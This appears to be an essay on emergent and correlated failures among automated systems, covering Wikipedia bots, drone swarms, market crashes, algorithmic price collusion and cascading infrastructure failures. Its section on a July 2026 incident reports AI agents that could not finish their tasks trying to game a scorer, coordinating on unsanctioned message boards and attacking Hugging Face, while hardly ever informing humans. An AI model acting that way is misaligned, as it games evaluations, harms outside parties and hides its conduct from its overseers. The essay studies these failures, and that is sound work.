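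*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) examined what the bots were doing and found that most of the reverts were maintenance. In one example, an editor renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States by adding spaces around the dash, and Xqbot redirected an old title to the new name. Later that year another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot restored the old title's previous redirect. By the usual measure DarknessBot had reverted Xqbot, but both bots were running the same code to do the same job. Repairs of this kind made up 45% of bot–bot reverts to articles on English Wikipedia, and maintaining links between languages made up another 49%.

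Geiger and Halfaker estimate that at most 4% of bot–bot reverts to articles across seven language editions of Wikipedia were real conflicts, and probably about 0.5%, or 3,007 reverts. For the lower figure, they counted only reverts made within 180 days on pages where the same two bots had clashed more than once, and excluded known kinds of maintenance. They classified the edits largely by the bots' comments, which can be wrong. One faulty bot deleted references but described its edits as rescuing them. Still, the correction is convincing because it takes into account the purpose of each edit. Tsvetkova and colleagues had themselves concluded that the conflict they observed no longer occurs, because Wikipedia began storing links between languages in a central database in 2013.

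One of the few real conflicts, between Mathbot and FrescoBot, is a clear case of emergence. Mathbot maintained lists of mathematical topics and wrote some of its links in a long form, while FrescoBot shortened such links wherever it found them. Each bot did what its developer intended, and testing either one alone would have found nothing wrong. They reverted each other 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012, when a developer fixed the problem. In contrast, a larger conflict in July 2016, with 396 reverts, was caused by a bug in one of the two bots, which a tester could have found by testing that bot alone.

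When Mathbot and FrescoBot came into conflict, the people around them adapted, not the bots. In every conflict that Geiger and Halfaker examined, Wikipedia's volunteers had already noticed and resolved the problem. The complex adaptive system here therefore consists of the bots and their developers. It was sometimes slow to correct itself, which was tolerable because the damage was a link in the wrong format.

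### Drone swarms and military AI principles

Armies have less time to override automated systems. During the Iraq war in 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. According to Hammond and colleagues, its operators had one minute to override it and decided to trust it.

Several armed forces have adopted principles that call for AI whose behaviour people can understand. Daniel Trusilo of the University of St. Gallen argues in the Lieber Institute's *Implications of Emergent Behavior for Ethical AI Principles for Defense* that these principles are hard to apply to systems with emergent behaviour. NATO's principles include explainability and traceability. An Australian document on ethical AI in defence says people should always be able to discover the basis of an AI system's decisions. The British defence ministry wants ways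 to understand a system throughout its life, but considers absolute transparency neither desirable nor practicable.

Trusilo's main example is a drone swarm, a group of drones that coordinate with one another. Each drone's path depends on what its neighbours do, so it is hard to predict and may be impossible to explain by looking at that drone alone. He argues that this can make the swarm as a whole more reliable and harder for an enemy to defend against.

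Suppose 20 drones have to search an area, any 12 of them can cover it by spreading out, and each has an 80% chance of surviving. At least 12 will survive about 99% of the time, so a planner can be fairly sure that the whole area will be searched, even without knowing which drone will search which part. The 99% figure assumes that losses are independent, so it doesn't hold if one jammer can disable all 20 drones at once. Trusilo reports no trials of real swarms, so his claim about reliability describes a possibility rather than a measured result.

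A commander might reply that she doesn't predict every movement of her soldiers either. She needs to know where the swarm can go, what it can attack, how long it will operate and whether it will stop on command. Trusilo's article partly supports this reply, because he thinks critics and supporters of swarms can both be right, depending on the level at which they assess the system.

The reply works well for limits that each drone can follow by itself, but less well for limits on what the drones do in combination. If every drone stays inside a ten-kilometre square, the swarm does too, however the drones influence one another. Suppose, however, that planners approve a single small strike on a warehouse because it would not harm the families next door. Ten drones that each follow this rule could strike the same warehouse within seconds and bring down the neighbouring house. Every drone would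 have stayed within its own limit, but nobody would have approved the combined attack. Preventing this requires a limit on the group, such as a shared count of strikes, and the drones have to keep the count correct when they lose contact with one another. Trusilo notes that communications may degrade in combat, and the count is most likely to fail when they do.

The commander's reply is also about prediction, but traceability matters after an attack too. One drone's log might show that it turned because a neighbour sent a signal, but not why the neighbour sent it. To explain a wrongful strike, investigators would need matching records from all the drones involved, including any the enemy destroyed. Without those records, an army may still be able to predict a swarm's limits, but it would struggle to learn from a mistake or show the victims' families what happened.

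### The July 2026 agent incident

Unlike Wikipedia's bots, which each followed a fixed routine, AI agents can write to one another, divide up work and change their plans in response to what they read. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation.

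METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest independent account of what followed. METR evaluates AI systems, and two of its staff worked at OpenAI for six days with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They report that ExploitGym's developers believe roughly 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken using the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for others. One asked for help on 8 July, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were writing on the same message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

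The agents attacked mainly to find out how ExploitGym would score them. They believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer as well as whether it was right. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it, either directly or through others. Agents set up mailboxes, agreed on words for pausing or vetoing a plan, and began signing some messages cryptographically after cases of mistaken identity. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing so that others could learn from the results. The agents also sometimes coordinated badly. One announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and took their silence as consent.

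Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One reasoned "task impossible, peers doing it" and continued. When an agent asked on the message board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent complied. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human what was happening, and none in which it tried to. Some agents instead raised their concerns on the board, as if it were an authority.

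The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR warns that the analysing agents may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the behaviour was. The counts of messages and participants are probably more reliable than the accounts of what particular agents intended.

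### Emergence or shared training

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single internal OpenAI model, and they all had the same kind of task. Copies of one program may do the same thing at the same time without influencing one another, just as thermostats of the same make all turn on at 19 degrees. If that explains the incident, then OpenAI's training of the model and the impossible tasks caused it, and calling it emergent adds little.

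Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Two agents seem to have invented mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. Agents understood messages that looked too cryptic for an outsider to follow, perhaps because copies of one model working on similar tasks share much of the context. OpenAI has said its agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaboration in some cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments so readily.

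Shared training explains much less about how the attack spread. Early on 11 July one agent found a way into part of Hugging Face's systems and told the others. Participation among agents on the board then rose from about 20% to over 90%. Copies working in isolation would each have had to make the same discovery. The experiments in which agents risked their own tasks also depended on other agents being there to use the results, because an agent that has finished its run can't use what it learned. METR judges that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. It adds that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents more than it helped them.

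Training and the impossible tasks probably explain why so many agents were prone to cheat and cooperate, while interaction explains how one agent's discovery turned into an attack by 700. The clearest test would be to run the same model on the same tasks without letting the agents communicate. If isolated agents attacked outside companies at a similar rate, the case for emergence would be weak. The investigators could not run this test because OpenAI had restricted access to the model, and how training produced the behaviour was outside their remit.

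The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants future investigations to ask whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether it emerged suddenly. Both could be true. Training may give every agent a tendency to help its peers, which has no visible effect until the agent has peers to help.

### What tests of single agents miss

Hammond and colleagues observe that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. They sort the resulting failures by the agents' goals and their designers' intentions. Agents that share a goal may *miscoordinate*, roughly as Mathbot and FrescoBot did when both were meant to improve the encyclopedia. Agents with different goals may come into *conflict*. Agents may also *collude*, or cooperate against their designers' wishes, as trading algorithms can learn to do and as OpenAI's agents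 did in July. An agent that readily shares information and follows another agent's plan is less likely to miscoordinate but can collude more easily, so the same skill can count in its favour in one test and against it in another.

A guarantee proved for one learning agent can fail when several learn together. In *Q-learning*, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Under modest conditions, a program that learns alone is certain to settle on the best policy. When several such programs with partly conflicting goals learn together, their policies can cycle forever.

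The reason is easiest to see in a game where two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if they match while the other wins if they differ. A learner soon finds the winning reply to an opponent who always shows heads. Against another learner, the winning reply keeps changing because the opponent is also responding to earlier rounds. Hammond and colleagues also cite models in which behaviour becomes chaotic more often as the number of learners rises. As far as they know, nobody has seen this in the most advanced AI systems, and they note that most of the research uses simple programs in small, abstract games.

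Experiments with language models have begun to fill this gap. Hammond and colleagues mention one from 2024 in which models resorted to coercion or manipulation after researchers had merely assigned them roles. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) studied larger groups of 24 to 200 agents. In each round, two agents picked a name from a list without seeing each other's choice. They gained points if their choices matched and lost points if they did not. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, and nobody told it that it belonged to a group.

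The groups still settled on a single name that nearly every agent used. They also settled on some names much more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference in their first choice. A small number of agents that always used the same alternative name sometimes got the rest to adopt it.

A hypothetical example shows how unbiased agents can produce a biased group. Suppose 24 agents start by choosing A or B with equal probability. After a mismatch, an agent that chose B switches 60% of the time, while an agent that chose A switches 40% of the time. Each mismatch adds 0.2 users of A on average, and the group eventually agrees on A more than 99% of the time. A tester who looked only at first choices would find no bias.

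The tester could still find the bias in a single agent by giving it an invented history of mismatches and seeing how often it switched. Group experiments are useful partly because they show which histories are worth trying. For the July incident, OpenAI could similarly have shown one agent a fake message board full of peers attacking an outside company, and recorded whether it joined in. That test takes little effort, but few people would think to run it on agents they expect to work in isolation.

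Choosing letters or made-up names is also very different from defending a city or running a hospital. The agents lost a few points for a mismatch, and they had no tools and no reason to deceive anyone. Hammond and colleagues therefore ask for more simulations and for studies of how well simulations match real deployments. The July incident is a rare case in which investigators could examine a large group of capable agents outside a planned experiment, but it involved mostly one model and one kind of task. Groups that mix models from several companies may cooperate less easily, or may fail in ways that copies of a single model would not. METR notes reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents, so the habit of looking for peers is probably not unique to OpenAI's model.

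## Correlated behaviour in finance

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of one model, so many of them unsurprisingly reasoned alike. Rival investment funds also act alike if they buy the same models, study the same data or follow the same rules. The market as a whole can then become more dangerous even if each fund is prudent.

Suppose 100 funds each hold £50 million of the same bonds, bought with £10 million of their own money and £40 million of loans. Each fund's rules limit its holdings to five times its own money. The bonds fall by 2%, so each fund loses £1 million. With £9 million of its own money left, each fund may hold only £45 million of bonds, so it sells £4 million worth.

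The rule is sensible, because a fund that ignored it could soon be unable to repay its lenders. One fund selling alone would hardly move the price, but all 100 sell. If £400 million of sales lowers the price by another 1%, every fund is over its limit again and has to sell more. By the time the selling stops, the bonds have fallen by nearly 4%. If there are fewer buyers and the same sales lower the price by 2%, the total fall is about 10%.

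No fund made a mistake here, and a more accurate model would have produced the same recommendation for each of them. Investors with different limits or different holdings would have helped, because they could have bought while the others sold.

### Why a hundred models may be worth only two

*Correlated failure* is the failure of many systems at once because they share data, models, suppliers or strategies. Having many systems protects against error only if their errors tend to cancel out. Suppose *n* models estimate the value of a bond, each with an error of variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors has *n* terms of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average error:

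$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

The second term shrinks as *n* grows, but the first does not. With 100 models, the results are as follows.

| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the average error | Independent models that would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10σ | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.33σ | about 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.71σ | about 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.95σ | about 1 |

If a single model is typically wrong by £1, the average of 100 such models is typically wrong by 10p when their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically wrong by 71p, and adding another 900 models with the same correlation reduces this by less than a penny.

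The correlation between models' errors can also change. Models trained on data from the same calm decade may make small, unrelated errors in ordinary months, then fail together in a pandemic that none of their data included. A supervisor who measured a correlation of 0.1 in a quiet year could not rely on that figure in a crisis.

The formula covers shared mistakes, but the bond example shows that investors can also respond identically to correct information. Better models may make this problem worse. As models get closer to the truth, they also agree more with one another, so their owners are more likely to want the same trade at the same moment.

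### How AI could add to the risk

Svetlova (2022), in *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*, lists several ways AI could increase *systemic risk*, the risk that the whole financial system breaks down. She distinguishes AI from older trading software, which followed written rules such as buying whatever had recently risen. AI might instead learn that chief executives' tweets are more informative than their companies' annual reports.

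One danger is that a few suppliers of data and algorithms become so widely used that the financial system depends on them. Their customers may also *herd*, or trade in the same direction at the same time. Firms without a common supplier can herd too, because successful methods spread when employees change jobs or when rivals copy and reverse-engineer one another's programs. Even if every firm builds its own model, their trading decisions could therefore be far from independent.

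AI may also connect market participants in new ways. Citing the World Economic Forum, Svetlova raises the possibility that trading systems learn to collude, which could cause violent price swings. In the example given, however, the algorithms continually bid against each other, which sounds more like competition. The experiments described below show more clearly what learned collusion looks like.

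The last danger is that human traders may stop trading if they no longer understand what the trading programs are doing. The programs then treat the lack of buyers as a sign of bad sentiment and keep selling at lower prices. This feedback loop can arise even though both groups are behaving reasonably. It makes sense for traders to stay out of a market they don't understand, and for programs to sell if they have learned that a lack of buyers usually precedes a fall.

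Svetlova calls these routes hypotheses that need to be checked against data. When she wrote, about 80% of trades were automated, but advanced AI drove only a minor share of them. Her case for concern is strongest on herding, because funds have herded without AI and shared models could plausibly make that more common. Her case is weaker on collusion, which she supports only with a scenario.

### A risk imposed on other people

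Svetlova regards systemic risk as an ethical matter because the people who create it are usually not the ones who suffer most from it. She uses the example of a Spanish farmer who has never owned a share but whose income falls after a crash in New York and London. He neither took part in the trades nor was consulted about them, and he may have no savings. Even if the traders lose more money, he can lose more of his ability to lead a secure life.

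For Svetlova, the moral problem is the build-up of risks that others impose on vulnerable people, rather than the eventual harm as such. The farmer therefore has a complaint even in a year without a market crash, just as people have a complaint against a reckless driver who endangers them but does not hit them.

The farmer also benefits from financial markets, which may give him a cheaper loan for a tractor or a better pension. Almost everything people do puts somebody else at slight risk, so a risk to outsiders does not seem objectionable in itself. The complaint is more convincing when the extra risk comes from a practice that mainly benefits traders, such as getting a slightly faster or cheaper model from the same supplier as everyone else. Svetlova therefore treats fairness here as a question of how risks are distributed. Testing for bias against a group of customers would not answer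 that question, because the farmer is not a customer of any of the firms.

Accurate predictions can create such risks too. Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues (2019), in *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues*, imagine an AI platform which forecasts that maize yields will drop by 20% in a region that grows a tenth of the world's supply, a loss of only 2% of world production. Even if the forecast is correct, growers who see it might hoard their maize. Hoarding makes sense for a grower who expects scarcity, but it could sharply raise prices for the roughly 820 million people who are already short of food. During the food crisis of 2008, large maize exporters banned exports, which made the shortage worse elsewhere.

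### The crash of 6 May 2010

Svetlova uses three market shocks to support her argument. The earliest is the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and securities, reported the results of the official inquiry in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes that report's account at length.

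Investors were already nervous that afternoon. At 2:32 a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 index of American shares and were worth about $4.1 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the group used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. It could instead have sold the contracts as a single block or managed the sale manually.

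Trading volume is a poor guide to how much a market can absorb. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one 14-second spell, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. A program that set its pace by volume would have sold faster in response to those trades, although hardly anyone new was buying.

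By 2:45, orders to buy E-mini contracts had dropped to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover, but many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08, the E-mini was almost back to where it had started.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined the records of every account that traded the contract. They found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the previous three days, while slower market makers changed their behaviour. Together, these intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts, but the seller wanted to sell 75,000. The high-frequency programs' usual trading was no longer enough to keep the market orderly.

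Chilton (2010) concluded in *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, that "there was no one culprit" for the flash crash of May 2010. That may have been premature, because in 2015 the US Department of Justice accused a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, of misleading other traders by placing large E-mini sell orders that he meant to cancel. His orders may have contributed to the crash, but they could have had such a large effect only because so many other participants reacted to the same signals.

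The seller's program followed a fixed rule, and the official explanation does not depend on software that learns. The crash is good evidence that interacting automated systems can make a market collapse, but it is not evidence about AI in Svetlova's sense.

### The Treasury market on 15 October 2014

The second event was shorter and harder to explain. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and then rebounded. Yields fall when prices rise, so prices jumped suddenly and then dropped, although people often call the event a mini-crash. The only notable news that day was slightly disappointing retail sales, published an hour earlier.

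The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015), written by staff of five US agencies, found no single cause for what happened in the twelve minutes. No unusually large order explained it, and investors' overall positions changed only modestly during that time.

The staff did find that the market had become thin. After the retail sales figures, banks and high-speed trading firms both became more cautious. The banks widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and for a time offered few or no bonds for sale on the main electronic platforms. The trading firms kept their prices close together but offered smaller quantities. Both are normal ways to limit losses in an uncertain market, but together they left fewer orders available, so each trade could move the price further.

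The market also depended on a small number of firms. The ten most active high-speed firms accounted for more than 90% of that group's trading in the bonds themselves, and the ten most active banks accounted for nearly 80% of trading by banks. If some of these firms became cautious at the same time, there were few others to replace them.

The main findings concern the growth of high-speed electronic trading and don't identify any role for learning systems. U.S. Treasury staff raised the possibility that faster trading improves markets on an average day but also leads to rare, severe disruptions. If so, a firm or regulator that tracked only average trading costs would see an improvement while the risk of severe disruptions grew.

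### March 2020

Svetlova's third case is the fall in share prices at the start of the pandemic. She reports that the main share indices dropped by 12–13% on 16 March 2020. She cites Andrew Lo, an economist at MIT, who attributed the fall to synchronised losses among AI models and compared it with August 2007, when several funds that traded using mathematical models lost heavily at the same time. Svetlova calls the 2020 fall a "foretaste" of what AI could do.

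The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, gave a quite different explanation in its *Holistic Review of the March Market Turmoil* (2020). The review traced the shock to the pandemic and the measures to contain it. Investors first moved from risky assets to safe ones, as they usually do in a crisis. In mid-March they began to sell even relatively safe assets, including US government bonds, because they wanted cash. Dealers had trouble absorbing the sales, and the large sales and the dealers' reluctance to buy reinforced each other.

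In a close parallel to the bond example, the FSB noted that investors in certain funds may have had an incentive to withdraw their money before others did. If a fund sells its best assets to pay the first to leave at today's price, those who stay bear the cost. Leaving early is then prudent for each investor but harmful to the group. Hedge funds were among the largest sellers of government bonds, according to FA Magazine's *U.S. Regulators Inch Closer to Treasuries Market Reforms*.

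The selling eased only after central banks intervened on a large scale. From March to June, the Federal Reserve bought about $1.6 trillion of government bonds and $700 billion of mortgage-backed securities, according to the New York Fed. The intervention protected people like Svetlova's farmer from a worse crisis, but it also left public institutions with financial risk that private investors had helped to create.

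AI models may well have lost money together in March 2020, since none had learned from a comparable pandemic. But that would not mean they caused the fall, and the need for cash, the withdrawals and dealers' limited capacity explain most of what happened without AI. The word "foretaste" therefore seems too strong. All three episodes show how similar behaviour makes markets fragile, but not how much learning systems would add to that fragility.

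### Algorithms that learn not to compete

Experiments offer more direct evidence about learning, although most of them concern shop prices rather than financial markets. The best known is Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They simulated two competing firms, each with its own Q-learning program to set its price. Each program chose from 15 prices and remembered only the previous round's prices. The programs could not communicate and were not instructed to cooperate.

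The programs learned to charge more than competing firms would. Calvano and colleagues measured this by how far profits rose from the competitive level towards the level of a monopoly:

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi_{\text{competition}}}{\pi_{\text{monopoly}} - \pi_{\text{competition}}}$$

Here π is the average profit per firm. Δ is 0 under full competition and 1 when the firms together earn as much as a single company would. In the main experiment Δ was about 0.85. It dropped to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four, so adding competitors weakened collusion but did not eliminate it.

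The researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round, to test whether prices were high simply because the programs had failed to learn how to compete. The other program cut its price in response, and over the next several rounds both prices returned to roughly their earlier levels. Human cartels discourage cheating in the same way, since a firm that undercuts its partners gains customers briefly and then loses profits in the price war that follows.

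The main objection is that the programs learn slowly, over hundreds of thousands of rounds. A shop that changed its price once a day would need more than 1,300 years for 500,000 rounds, and by then its costs, customers and rivals would have changed. Firms could train a program in a simulation first, but it would then face a real competitor trained in a different simulation. The experiment also used a stable market and nearly identical programs.

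In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023), Abada and Lambin argued that high prices can arise because programs stop exploring alternatives too early, and not because they have learned a sophisticated way to punish cheating. Customers pay too much either way, but the remedy may differ. If a program has stopped exploring too early, its developers might make it competitive by having it experiment for longer.

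Some evidence from real markets comes from German petrol stations, which Assad, Clark and colleagues studied in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). They inferred from changes in pricing patterns which stations had adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had apparently adopted it. This fits the theory, but the researchers could not observe the software, so they could not tell what it had learned.

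### From prices to trading

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a financial market in which several Q-learning programs have private information about an asset's value. A program profits by buying when the asset is too cheap, but heavy buying raises the price and reveals the information. The programs would earn more as a group if each traded cautiously, but each can increase its own profit by trading more than the others.

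The programs learned to hold back from aggressive trading in two ways. When there was little random trading by others, they could infer from the price whether a rival had traded too aggressively, and they responded by trading aggressively themselves, resembling the price wars in Calvano and colleagues' experiment. When there was a lot of random trading, the price was too noisy to reveal a rival's behaviour, yet the programs still held back. Aggressive trades sometimes lost money by bad luck, and programs that suffered such losses early on stopped trading aggressively, so they never learned that it was profitable on average. Because all the programs learned in the same way, they all developed the same bias, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity".

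The second result connects collusion with correlated errors, because the programs earn extra profits by sharing a mistake. They do not watch or punish one another, and each would behave in much the same way if its rivals were replaced. An investigator who looked only for retaliation would find none, but other investors would still face prices that reflect less information than they could. How often this happens in real markets is unknown, because trading firms use more varied methods and can test an aggressive strategy on historical data before giving up on it.

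Large language models weaken the objection about slow learning, because their training already covers a great deal about pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of agents based on GPT-4 set prices over 300 rounds. The agents reached prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. Seemingly harmless wording in their instructions made a large difference. Agents whose instructions stressed long-term profit charged more than agents whose instructions also said that lower prices usually sell more goods. A firm could therefore raise prices across a market without intending to, and two firms that used the same instruction template might do so together.

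In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee, economists at the US central bank, repeated a laboratory experiment on herding with language models in place of human traders. The models relied more on their own information than people had and were less likely to copy other traders, but they could be led to herd when the researchers explicitly guided them to maximise profit. This is evidence against the assumption that AI must increase herding, but the experiment tested only herding by copying. Models that ignore other traders can still make the same trade if they have received the same training and the same news.

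### Safeguards that can make a fall worse

Some of the methods that investors and exchanges use to limit losses can add to a fall. A *stop-loss order* is an instruction to sell automatically if the price drops to a certain level. Suppose a share trades at £100, and different investors have placed stop-loss orders at £98, £96 and £94. Bad news takes the price to £98, which triggers the first group of orders. If each group's sales push the price down by another £2, the first group triggers the second, the second triggers the third, and the share ends at £92, although the news justified a fall only to £98. In 2010 many small investors' stop-loss orders had a similar effect on individual shares, because they arrived when there were few buyers left.

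A *circuit breaker* pauses trading after a large or rapid price change. The pause can move the problem to other assets if investors sell those instead. Investors who expect a pause may also hurry to sell before it begins. Svetlova adds that a market can become unstable when most participants withdraw at the same time, even if each has a good reason.

A *kill switch* lets a firm turn off its own trading program. In a 2017 passage that Svetlova quotes, the FSB warned that users who doubt their AI tools may all use their kill switches at the same time. Each firm might then wait for the others to return before turning its own program back on. If those programs were supplying most of the orders to buy, turning them off would remove those orders when they were most needed.

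The case for keeping these safeguards is still strong. The exchange designed its five-second pause in 2010 to stop chains of stop-loss orders. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place, and the exchange then set a new price by auction. This gave buyers time to appear. The price stabilised as soon as trading resumed. The timing makes it likely that the pause caused the recovery, though a single case doesn't prove it. Individual shares kept falling, which suggests that the pause covered too little of the market, not that it was a mistake.

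Kill switches are also the best protection against a malfunctioning program. In 2012 the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes because of faulty software, and a quick way to shut it down would have saved most of the money. But kill switches are dangerous when every firm has the same doubt and shuts down at once. A firm usually cannot tell whether the problem is its own or shared, because it sees its own losses but not its rivals' plans.

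Stop-loss orders are harder to defend in their simplest form, because an investor can instead set a minimum price below which the order will not sell. In the example, an order triggered at £98 with a minimum of £97 would not have sold at £94. The investor then risks keeping a share that continues to fall, so the minimum protects the market partly at her expense.

### Assessments by financial regulators

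Financial authorities now take correlated behaviour among AI systems seriously, although they mostly describe it as a growing vulnerability rather than a cause of past crises. In *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the FSB listed dependence on a few suppliers and greater market correlation among its main concerns, along with cyberattacks and weaknesses in models, data and governance. These concerns are close to Svetlova's routes, except that the FSB gives collusion less prominence.

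The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed firms in 2024. Three quarters of those that responded already used AI, but only 2% of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The three most commonly named model suppliers accounted for 44% of all mentions. The results therefore support worries about shared suppliers more than worries about machines trading without supervision, at least at that time.

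In April 2025 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial intelligence in the financial system* that firms using similar models could take similar positions and then sell together under stress. It also considered the possibility that a trading model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely, though it did not claim that any model had done so. A program rewarded only for profit could learn this by trial and error, without being instructed to, much as Calvano and colleagues' programs discovered price wars.

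Scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system, gave a similar analysis in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025). They listed uniform models, concentration among suppliers, speed and excessive trust in AI among the features that could amplify a crisis. Their proposals include adjusting circuit breakers and the amounts of capital and cash that financial firms must hold. A larger reserve would help the funds in the bond example regardless of why they acted alike, because a fund with room below its limit would not have to sell after a 2% fall.

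Regulators know less about how similar firms' systems are. The FSB found in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring AI and lacked comparable data. Germany requires firms to label each trading decision with a number identifying the algorithm behind it, but the label alone does not show whether two firms' algorithms were built on the same model or trained on the same data. Without that information, supervisors can count the trading systems in use but cannot tell how independent their decisions are.

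## Failures that spread between energy, water and transport

The investment funds in the previous section got into trouble together because they were alike. A power line and a mobile phone mast have little in common, but a failure of the line can still shut down the mast, which needs electricity. The people who restore the electricity need phones, so losing the mast can also delay the repair.

*Coupling* is the degree to which one system depends on another to work. A *cascade* is a failure that spreads from one part or system to others that depend on it. Suppose a storm cuts the power to a town, and the repair will take six hours. The phone masts have batteries for four hours. When the batteries run out, the engineers lose contact with their control room and the last two hours of work take six, so the power returns after ten hours. The water company's pumps have fuel for eight hours, which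 would have covered the original repair but not the longer one, so they stop too. If the phone masts' batteries had lasted six hours, the repair would have finished on time and the pumps would have kept running.

### Why two linked networks can collapse suddenly

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009 preprint; published in *Nature* in 2010) models this kind of dependence mathematically. The model has two networks, for example power stations and the computers that control them, with random links within each network. Each station is paired with one computer, and each depends on the other. A node (a station or a computer) works only if its partner works and it belongs to the largest connected cluster in its own network.

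The cascade begins when a random share of the stations fails. Their computers fail with them. Other stations are now cut off from the main cluster, so they stop working and take their own computers down. This breaks up the computer network, which disables more stations, and so on until no more nodes fail. If *p* is the share of nodes that survive the initial damage and *k* is the average number of links per node, the share *P* still working at the end satisfies

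$$P = p\,(1 - e^{-kP})^2$$

The term in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one link to the working core. It is squared because both a node and its partner must have such a link. For a single network, the formula is the same without the square.

A single network with *k* links per node keeps a working core as long as more than 1/*k* of its nodes remain. Two interdependent networks need more than 2.4554/*k*. With four links per node, these thresholds are 25% and about 61%.

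| Nodes left after the initial damage | Still working, single network | Still working, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 65% | 59% | 46% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 60% | 53% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually to nothing, while the two linked networks still have 31% of their nodes working just above the threshold and none below it.

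The collapse can also look as if it is stopping. If 60% of the nodes survive the initial damage, the share still working falls to 53% after one round of failures and 34% after five. It then drops by only one or two points a round, to 27% after ten rounds. An operator might think the worst was over at that point, but about five rounds later no nodes are working.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that a few highly connected hubs, which help a single network withstand random failures, make linked networks more likely to collapse when the average number of links is the same. Hubs help a single network because most random failures hit minor nodes. But when networks are linked, a hub in one may depend on a minor node in the other. A major control centre, for example, may depend on a small substation at the end of a line, and it fails when the substation does.

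Real infrastructure doesn't fit most of the model's assumptions. Many masts, hospitals and pumping stations have backup power, so they don't fail at the same moment as their supplier. *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Networks with Multiple Supply-Demand Links and Functionality Thresholds* (2017) lets each node have several suppliers, and cites an earlier result that weaker coupling makes the collapse gradual instead of abrupt. A town with its own power plant may also keep running after it loses contact with the national grid. *Cascading failures in interdependent networks with finite functional components* (2016) accounts for this by letting smaller clusters keep working.

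Correcting the original model can also make the outlook worse. Real lines mostly connect neighbouring places instead of random ones, and the 2017 paper cites work by Bashan and colleagues on the "extreme vulnerability" of interdependent networks laid out in physical space. The model also leaves out repair crews and the overloads that can occur when one line fails and its current shifts to others, so the figure of 61% is not a forecast for any real grid. The contrast between gradual and abrupt failure is more general, and it also appears in a later review, *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020). An engineer who tests a power grid in isolation may overestimate how much damage it can take.

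### Where AI enters the chain

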